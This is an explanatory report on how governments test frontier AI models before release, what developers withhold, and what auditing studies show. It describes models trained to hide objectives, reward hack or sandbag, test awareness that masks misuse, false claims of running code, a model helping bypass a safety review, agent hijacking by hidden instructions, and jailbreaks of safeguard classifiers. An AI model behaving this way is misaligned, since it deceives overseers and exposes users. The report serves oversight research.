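# Government testing of AI models before release: what developers may withhold, from model weights to user data

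## What a government tester can ask for and what a developer can withhold

Several governments now test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, before the public can use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The testers include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). They look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and check whether the developer's safeguards work.

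Suppose a developer gives a government tester access to an unreleased model only through an interface. The tester can send thousands of requests and read the answers, but if the model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell why. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or the developer may have placed an instruction before the request that forbids the subject. The reason matters because users can often get around a refusal or a filter to reach knowledge the model has. To find the reason, the tester has to ask the developer for more than the interface.

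Developers in the United States and Britain take part voluntarily, so they mostly decide what the tester receives. Governments can also hinder access. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* (October 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

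### Six kinds of material

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. A tester who has the weights can watch the model's internal signals, calculate which change to a prompt would overcome a refusal, and train the model further to see whether suppressed abilities return. Developers guard weights more closely than anything else, because anyone who copies them can run the model, with or without its safeguards, and no one can recall the copy. In a statement of its security approach, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models and intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a better one.

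Source code is the set of human-readable programs that train, run and safeguard a model. A training script shows a tester how the developer ran the training but rather little about what the model can do. Having it mostly saves the tester time. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining a large model takes code and settings that developers often arrive at after weeks or months of trials, and an auditor without them starts from scratch. Safeguard code is different because the program is itself under test. Developers treat code as a trade secret, and the New York State Senate's 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill since amended, includes programs and code in its definition of trade secrets. While lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways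 to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It is at least plausible for training code, though it would be much harder to defend if applied to weights.

Training data is the material a model first learns from. A tester who knows that the developer filtered out papers on virology, and roughly how many slipped through, can aim questions at what remained. The tester can also check whether the data included the test questions, in which case a high score may only measure memory. The weights can't replace the data, because they hold aggregated patterns with no pointers back to sources, as Reason Foundation's *New York’s stalled AI bill would have blurred the line* explains. Developers resist sharing the data because rivals could copy how they choose and clean it, and probably also because it is unsettled whether training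 on copyrighted works is fair use. Reason Foundation also objects that engineers rarely keep exhaustive logs of every page or dataset they draw on. That is a fair objection to a demand for a complete list of sources, but a weaker one to a request for the filter's results, which a developer that filters its data ought to have.

Fine-tuning data consists of the smaller datasets that developers use after the main training to shape a model's behaviour, including examples of requests to refuse. A tester can use this data to see which dangers the developer trained against and look for any the developer missed. The data can also reveal a skew in who wrote or rated the examples. The main objection to sharing it is security, because a collection of hostile prompts is also useful to an attacker. A developer can grant access to this data without granting fine-tuning access, which is permission to train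 the model further on the tester's own examples, and can also do the reverse.

The system prompt holds standing instructions that the developer places before a user's message. It is the easiest of the six items to hand over because it is just text, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the lowest tier of disclosure. A tester who has the prompt can work out whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it was unable to or because it was following an instruction in the prompt. Developers worry that a leaked prompt would expose product design to rivals and the wording of the rules to attackers. Developers can rewrite a prompt at any time, so a test result covers only the version the tester saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can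 make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

User data means records of what people typed into a developer's products and what the models answered. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the clearest use for it. If the worry is that a novice will get help with an attack, the test prompts should read like a novice's, and a tester could take them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. Developers have reason to refuse, because the conversations are private and customers did not write them for a government. Testers also need user data less than the other five items. An unreleased model has few users, so the records would come from its predecessors, and neither Casper and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues include user conversations in their lists of what evaluators should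 see.

User data and training data overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic both listed user contributions as a source of their training data in summaries that California law requires, according to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. A rule that lets developers withhold all user data could therefore also let them withhold some training data.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

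Casper and colleagues borrowed three terms from software and security testing to describe an auditor's access to a model. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). Charnock and colleagues also count the responses of safety filters as grey-box, but they put the model's reasoning text, which it writes before an answer, under black-box access. With white-box access, the tester can inspect or alter the model's internals. This includes recording activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network as it processes a text, and computing gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.

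They added a fourth term, outside-the-box access, for the material around the model: code, data, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Only the weights, out of the six categories, affect where a tester's access falls on the scale from black-box to white-box. A tester could have full access to a model's internals without seeing any of its training data. One kind of access also doesn't make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has the full dataset.

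*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a reasonable case for black-box testing, arguing that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice and that the risks are smaller than with deeper access. But it treats black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when a tester needs more. Casper and colleagues' main reply is that there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testing can reveal a failure but can't establish that none exists.

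What a tester can learn through an interface also depends on which model the developer provides. With a reduced-safeguards model, a version with refusals or filters weakened or removed, the tester can learn a good deal about raw ability from outputs alone. UK AISI's 2024 list of what it needs begins with such a version and the one meant for release. It also includes the ability to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tuning through an interface, technical discussions with the developer's staff, and the developer's internal results. The list does not include weights, source code or training data. The institute may have left them out because it did not think they would be useful, or because it could not compel developers to provide them and did not expect to get them.

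By September 2025, developers were describing access close to that list. OpenAI reported that it had given UK AISI model variants without certain guardrails, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning text of its safety monitors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes direct access to scores from the company's classifiers, which screen requests and answers. UK AISI confirmed that both companies had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In the terms above, this is black-box and grey-box access plus some outside-the-box material.

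Charnock and colleagues keep the three colours in their 2026 taxonomy but move some of the borders.

| What the tester receives | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Not listed | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's own data | White-box | Grey-box |
| Full access to activations and gradients | White-box | White-box |
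| A copy of the weights | White-box | Not listed |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Model information |
| Source code | Outside-the-box | Not listed |

The term "grey-box access" therefore leaves open whether the tester could retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues also grade the information that comes with a model and the time allowed for the work. Their first level combines black-box access with minimal information, the second grey-box access with substantial information, and the third white-box access with comprehensive information. They think frontier companies could provide the second level today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also knew of no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than the first level covers, which is little more than the topics included and left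 out.

Only one column of the table includes a copy of the weights, because testers can do white-box work without one. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. For example, the tester might write a program that records activations while the model reads five hundred questions about pathogens. The developer runs the program on its own machines and sends back the measurements but not the weights. A limited version of this access is already an ordinary product. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface, so customers could change the model's weights without seeing them.

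White-box testing carries two risks even when the developer keeps the weights. The first is that some measurements could reveal them. Casper and colleagues observe that certain products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters, whereas disclosing a small subset of the weights would probably do no harm. They conclude that developers need a way to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. The second risk is that the developer learns the tester's methods, because the tests run on the developer's computers. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, but a developer that runs the analysis itself can hardly avoid seeing it. A law can still let a developer keep its weights without letting it refuse white-box testing, so drafters who want to permit both refusals need to provide for each separately.

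### Three things called an exclusion

Writers on AI testing use "exclusion" loosely for three different protections. An access exclusion is a rule or practice that keeps a category of material from the government entirely. Confidentiality protection lets the government receive the material but bars it from passing the material on or using it for other purposes. Redaction removes protected passages from a document before the developer publishes or submits it.

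A developer might, for example, have a record of how it filtered hazardous biology papers out of its training data, which shows that the filter missed 4 per cent of them. Under an access exclusion for training data, the tester never sees the record and may not know that it exists. Under confidentiality protection, the tester reads the whole record and writes harder questions on the subjects of the missed papers, but cannot show the record to a rival firm or a newspaper. Under redaction, the developer hands over the record with the 4 per cent figure blacked out.

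Redaction doesn't limit the test if the government holds the original and only the public gets the redacted copy. If the government gets the redacted copy, the tester can no more examine the missing 4 per cent than it could under an access exclusion, though it can see the gap and ask about it. Confidentiality protection doesn't limit the test, but it requires the government to keep the information secret. UK AISI says it does this through named lists of staff for each group, need-to-know access, and code names for each major developer and each pre-release test.

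Public disclosure also calls for less detail than disclosure to a government, because competitors and attackers can read anything made public. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are "legitimately confidential". They propose that outsiders read a summarised or redacted audit report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators read the full version. The public must then trust those who read the full version to speak up about problems. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to an AP report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

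California's Assembly Bill 2013 shows how little a public disclosure can contain. From 1 January 2026, it requires developers of generative AI to disclose detailed information about their training datasets, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic, which were among the first to comply, each addressed all twelve categories in the statute without naming a single dataset. A tester could not learn from these disclosures whether a particular collection of virology papers was used to train either company's models.

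## What testers miss when weights, data or prompts are withheld

The most direct evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a flaw into a model, give the model to people who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure), and they trained it further to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

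Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that outsiders can uncover an objective that someone has trained a model to hide. But four teams are too few to estimate how often outsiders would succeed, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. With only four teams and one model, nobody can separate the effect of a team's access from the skill of its members.

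Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the problem of small numbers by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the test without remembering the answer. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous scoring. With ordinary chat alone, including the ability to set the system prompt, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

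The best tools were black-box methods, which don't use the model's internals. When a second AI model wrote a varied set of text openings and the target continued them outside the chat format, success rose to 58.0 per cent. Having the target write the user's side of a conversation gave 53.2 per cent, and choosing the first words of its reply gave 51.6 per cent. These methods need an interface that accepts raw text, which an ordinary chat window does not, so testers can't use them if a developer offers black-box access only through its consumer chat product. Even with raw-text access, the same three techniques scored about the same as plain chat when there was no second model to write the inputs, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

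Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with stronger training against confession. The agent was built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools. Still, the experiment gives little evidence that seeing inside a model automatically helps a tester find more.

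### Weights and permission to train

Governments mostly test for dangerous abilities, which a model might conceal by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI had one team build models that underperform and another try to catch them. In the main game, two of the five models underperformed on certain tests and three were harmless. The game run by Marks and colleagues had no harmless models, so it could not measure false accusations. In the sandbagging game, the testers had the weights and could see every system prompt, but they did not know how the builders had trained the models or on what data.

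In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for a pattern associated with deception in the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They also said they were confident that only one of the five was fit to deploy, but that model was in fact sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

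| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Black-box | Missed one sandbagging model and threw suspicion on all three harmless ones |
| Probes for deception | White-box | Pointed to one sandbagging model, but harmless habits set off false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer to the test | Fine-tuning | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models, in one case only after the game |
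| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | Raised no sandbagging model's performance |

The score of two out of five understates how well the training worked. After using a single correct answer to train the model they had wanted to deploy, the testers raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. The other sandbagging model held back only on a set of computer security exercises, and the testers ran out of time before they could train it on those. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

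Training was less good at identifying which models were deliberately underperforming, because it sometimes improved the others too. One of those others gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, and the testers continued to suspect it. This may matter less to a government than it did in the game, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can help with an attack needs to see its best performance and doesn't need to know why its first score was low.

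The testers held the weights throughout, and only their permission to train changed between the phases. The game therefore can't show what a tester loses by working through an interface, but it suggests that holding the weights is of limited use without permission to train. Even that permission may not be enough, because training on one task did not restore the selective model's performance on another. A tester may need a correct answer to the kind of task being tested, which someone would have to write for a test about biological weapons.

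Taylor and colleagues caution that their result comes from one team of testers and ten models, counting those in a practice round. They also warn that a model deliberately built to underperform may respond to training more readily than one in which sandbagging emerged without being intended.

Training can also expose hidden behaviour that has nothing to do with ability. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small random share of the available parameters. A model that already has the behaviour, even if only in rare circumstances, should pick it up with a smaller share than a model that doesn't. To measure how readily a model picks it up, they divide its score on the behaviour after limited training by its score after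 training with all the available parameters.

One of the models tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has publicly available weights and sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5 per cent of the parameters available, the ratio was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search for triggering prompts had failed to find in the model. In a separate experiment with five planted behaviours, testers could distinguish the altered models from normal ones with limited training, but not with any of ten kinds of prompting attack.

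With this method, the tester has to guess the behaviour but not the circumstances that bring it out, which is an advantage over prompting. The tester also needs a second model or a set of unrelated behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues think a modified fine-tuning interface could support the method, but they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Tests that a model can recognise

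A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A tester who sees only outputs can search them for remarks about a test, but the model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for signals associated with being tested and try to suppress them. The usual technique, called steering, compares the activations produced by two contrasting sets of prompts and uses the difference to push the model's internal state in one direction as it runs. Anthropic used steering on Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, and reported the results in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*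 reports that misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse, increased when Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with being tested. A tester who could use the model only through an interface would have recorded just the better behaviour.

In its system card for the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described the effect of the same kind of suppression on deception as modest overall. Steering can also distort what it is meant to reveal. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. An increase in bad behaviour after steering is a reason to investigate further, but it does not directly measure how the model behaves in use.

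Developers examine the internals of their own models when testing them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, describes several methods of doing this as practical tools in its alignment assessment. An outside tester without white-box access has to accept the developer's account of the results or do without them.

### Training data and reasoning text

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model has to repair code based on a description of a fault, and tests it can't see check whether the repair works. Developers regularly quoted the scores as evidence of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

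OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning text showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. A tester who saw only the score would have counted the problem as solved without learning where the solution came from.

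To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and one of OpenAI's own models over as many as 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

OpenAI drew its conclusion from the models' outputs, so a tester can sometimes detect contamination without seeing the training data. But this method only catches what a model can recite. OpenAI points out that a model that has seen the answers, like a student who sees them before an exam, will do better even without memorising them. A tester with the training data could compare the model's scores on questions that appear in it and questions that don't.

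If a model was trained on the answers to a test of dangerous abilities, this contamination makes it look more capable than it is, which may lead to needless precautions. If the test instead measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination could make it look safer than it is. Private test questions are the obvious remedy, provided they stay private when the tester sends them through the developer's interface.

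The benchmark also had flawed problems, which access to training data would not have fixed. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

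There is less evidence about fine-tuning data. Taylor and colleagues withheld it from their testers throughout, so nobody knows how much it would have helped. Testers can infer some of its content in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than it could from prompts. In their own experiments, one hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. An AI agent followed that clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Neither approach recovers the full dataset, but both can help a tester decide what to investigate.

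Reasoning text doesn't always reveal why a model behaves as it does. The sandbagging models built by Taylor and colleagues had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so their text contained no sign that they were doing so. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict even with the reasoning in view, and that in some cases the reasoning misrepresented the cause. An admission in the text is useful evidence, but testers learn little from not finding one.

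### Prompts and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same set of games. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves and controls what the model can still see at the next step.

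With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but that does not explain the gap. At the highest effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the first harness and 98.6 per cent with the second. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent, respectively.

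OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

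The Standard harness is a fair way to compare developers, as ARC Prize argues. But a government tester usually wants to know what the model could do when someone uses it with the developer's best tools, and the lower score would have been badly misleading about that. OpenAI wouldn't have to hand over any source code to fix this, because both settings are available to its ordinary customers and the tester only has to know that they matter. The tester doesn't have to read the model's reasoning either, since the model benefited from what the second harness preserved even though ARC Prize could not see it.

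A system prompt can change behaviour just as sharply. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated process that finds an unexpected response, edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The researchers traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". A tester who can't see the system prompt can't remove that instruction to check whether it caused the behaviour. The researchers warn that many of their explanations are probably incomplete, although the measured effect of each edit doesn't depend on the explanation.

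Trying different prompts at random is a poor substitute for the withheld material. In the sandbagging game, the testers tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, in addition to the usual methods. Some irrelevant prompts raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of the sandbagging models.

### User data

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method tests a model before release by having it write the next reply in past conversations from OpenAI's products, then grading the replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that because the conversations are a representative sample of what users do, the replies can be used to estimate how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur after release. Real conversations also contain few of the cues that reveal a test, so the method offers a way to avoid test awareness without altering the model's internals.

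In a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether categories of bad behaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, counting only categories whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54 per cent of the time. The method works less well when a model uses files and other tools, because a replay has to reproduce their state as well as the conversation.

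Testing on samples of user conversations is weakest for the harms that most concern governments. If requests for help with a biological weapon occur once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for rare, severe risks. Testers without user data lose a good estimate of common failures and a source of realistic prompts, but they can still write direct tests for catastrophic failures.

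Public chat records might fill some of the gap. WildChat is a collection of conversations that users agreed to share, and OpenAI set out to compare results from about 100,000 of them with results from its private data. The results might differ because people who volunteer their conversations may leave out sensitive ones, and the ways people use AI have changed since the collection was made. A government could also ask the developer to run the simulation and report the rates. This would keep the conversations private, but the tester would depend on the developer's sampling and grading.

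### How far an interface can take a tester

Much dangerous-capability testing doesn't require a model's weights, data or prompts, because a success is enough to show that the model can do something. For example, a tester who sees a model break into a practice network through an interface doesn't need its weights to know that it can. Withheld material matters mostly when the model fails and the tester has to work out why. Testing a version with reduced safeguards rules out refusals as an explanation.

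Output-only methods also do reasonably well when nobody has worked hard to defeat them. Taylor and colleagues report that in the practice round of the sandbagging game, which used simpler models, the testers caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and accused none of the harmless ones. The researchers think today's models would probably not sandbag undetectably unless specifically trained to, though they give no firm assurance.

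Methods that read a model's internals remain unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the model's behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also use one of three tools for interpreting activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for agents built on three families of AI model. The tools affected the agent's answers, but misled it about as much as they helped. All three had been useful in earlier auditing games, which suggests that success at finding a planted flaw may not carry over to behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

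That experiment covered only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded methods that alter the model, because an agent that could intervene might have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Altering the model produced the better results elsewhere, in the single-answer training of Taylor and colleagues and the limited training of Kane and colleagues. On this evidence, a government with little bargaining power would do better to ask for permission to fine-tune the model than to read its activations. It should ask for the developer's own product settings in any case, since the developer loses almost nothing by disclosing them and they changed Astra's score by more than 35 points.

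## Voluntary testing agreements with the American and British institutes

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to submit a model, so each has to negotiate for access. The United States came closer to compulsion with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.2 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them, and what they had found in red-team tests, which deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The order did not require companies to hand over the weights or let government testers use the model. If a company reported that its red team had failed to get the model's help with a pathogen, officials could read the result but had no power under section 4.2 to repeat the test.

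The duty covered "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its developer released it with safeguards against those tasks.

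President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The duty to report ended, but the American institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

### The first agreements and joint tests

In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement doesn't mention weights, code or data, and it doesn't specify how early the companies must provide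 a model or how closely it must match the public version.

The two institutes soon tested two models together. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they had access for a limited period. The US institute also tested the model's safeguards and used a language model to grade the results (technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

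The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. The institutes compared it with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American team had help from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives these results:

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
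| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine learning model | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

On the American cybersecurity test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. On the other tests it matched or trailed them, even though it was OpenAI's newest model, possibly because the version OpenAI supplied had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

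A reader therefore can't tell whether the 17-point gap in software engineering reflects o1's ability or faults in the version tested. To settle this, the testers needed a working version and enough time to run the tests again, but not the weights or training data. This is a reason to test the version meant for release, which UK AISI included in its 2024 list of what it wants from developers.

The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1, then published them on 18 December, 13 days after the release, but UK AISI kept its biology results private. In the published American results, o1 scored about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice questions about biology research, and it scored higher when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools.

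### What OpenAI and Anthropic supplied

In September 2025, both companies published accounts of a different kind of work, in which the institutes mainly tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. Anthropic's account describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

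| Material | OpenAI to UK AISI | Anthropic to CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-safeguards models | Variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded |
| Unreleased safeguards | Non-public prototypes | Early versions of the classifiers |
| Safeguard documentation | Policy guidance on biological misuse and details of safeguard design | Architecture details, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, and lists of specific prohibited requests |
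| Signals from the safeguards | Reasoning text of the monitor models | Classifier scores |
| Changes to enforcement | Some mitigations and account bans switched off | Not listed |

OpenAI's list for CAISI, the American institute, is much shorter. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later tested the released product by attacking it.

The reasoning text that OpenAI supplied came from its monitors, separate models that check for misuse. A tester could use it to see why a monitor missed an attack, but not to tell whether GPT-5 was concealing an ability. OpenAI doesn't mention giving UK AISI the private reasoning of GPT-5 or ChatGPT Agent.

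Both companies say the access led to specific fixes. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including some about settings that let malicious content in or out without alerting the moderation system. Government testers found that material could get past Anthropic's classifiers if it came with a false claim that a human had already reviewed it. They also developed a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different requests, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

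OpenAI points out that some of the attacks on its safeguards would have been much harder for an ordinary criminal to develop, who would have neither the monitor's reasoning nor an account that the company had agreed not to ban. It also reports that by the end, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings along the way. But giving testers this help was a reasonable way to save time, because a small team with a few months has to stand in for a much larger number of attackers who can keep trying after release.

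CAISI's best result depended less on special access. It found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions in the material an agent reads take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had moved on to testing the released product, so customers were probably exposed until the fix.

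These accounts come from companies that chose which examples to publish, though UK AISI has confirmed the main points about access. They are good evidence that the institutes found real flaws, but they don't reliably show how often developers refused requests, because companies have little reason to publicize their refusals.

### Materials missing from the lists

Neither company lists a copy of the weights, source code, training data, fine-tuning data, system prompts or user data, and NIST's announcements don't mention them either. Anthropic's architecture details come closest to code, but they only describe how safeguards fit together. The institutes may still have seen some of this material, since NIST summarised its agreements without publishing them and a company might leave its most sensitive disclosures out of a public post. But the lists probably omit little, given that Charnock and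 colleagues knew of no outsider who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The September 2025 accounts also don't mention permission to fine-tune, which UK AISI asked for in 2024, though they cover most of the institute's other requests. Fine-tuning helped testers most in the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues.

CAISI is much freer when it tests an open-weight model. It has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. With a downloaded copy, a tester can run any white-box test for as long as the budget allows, without the developer's permission or knowledge. The tester also knows that the public has the same weights.

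When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the American government can examine them more closely than any public account shows it examining the weights of a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the download doesn't normally include the training data, user records or the filters around the company's own hosted service. Unlike a download, the agreements give the institutes time to test a model before release and inside knowledge of its safeguards.

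OpenAI has since offered private testers more access than it has publicly described giving either government. In November 2026, IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or evaluate AI systems. Depending on the work, they can receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems. Apollo will use training data and records of flagged behaviour to study whether models could covertly work against their developers.

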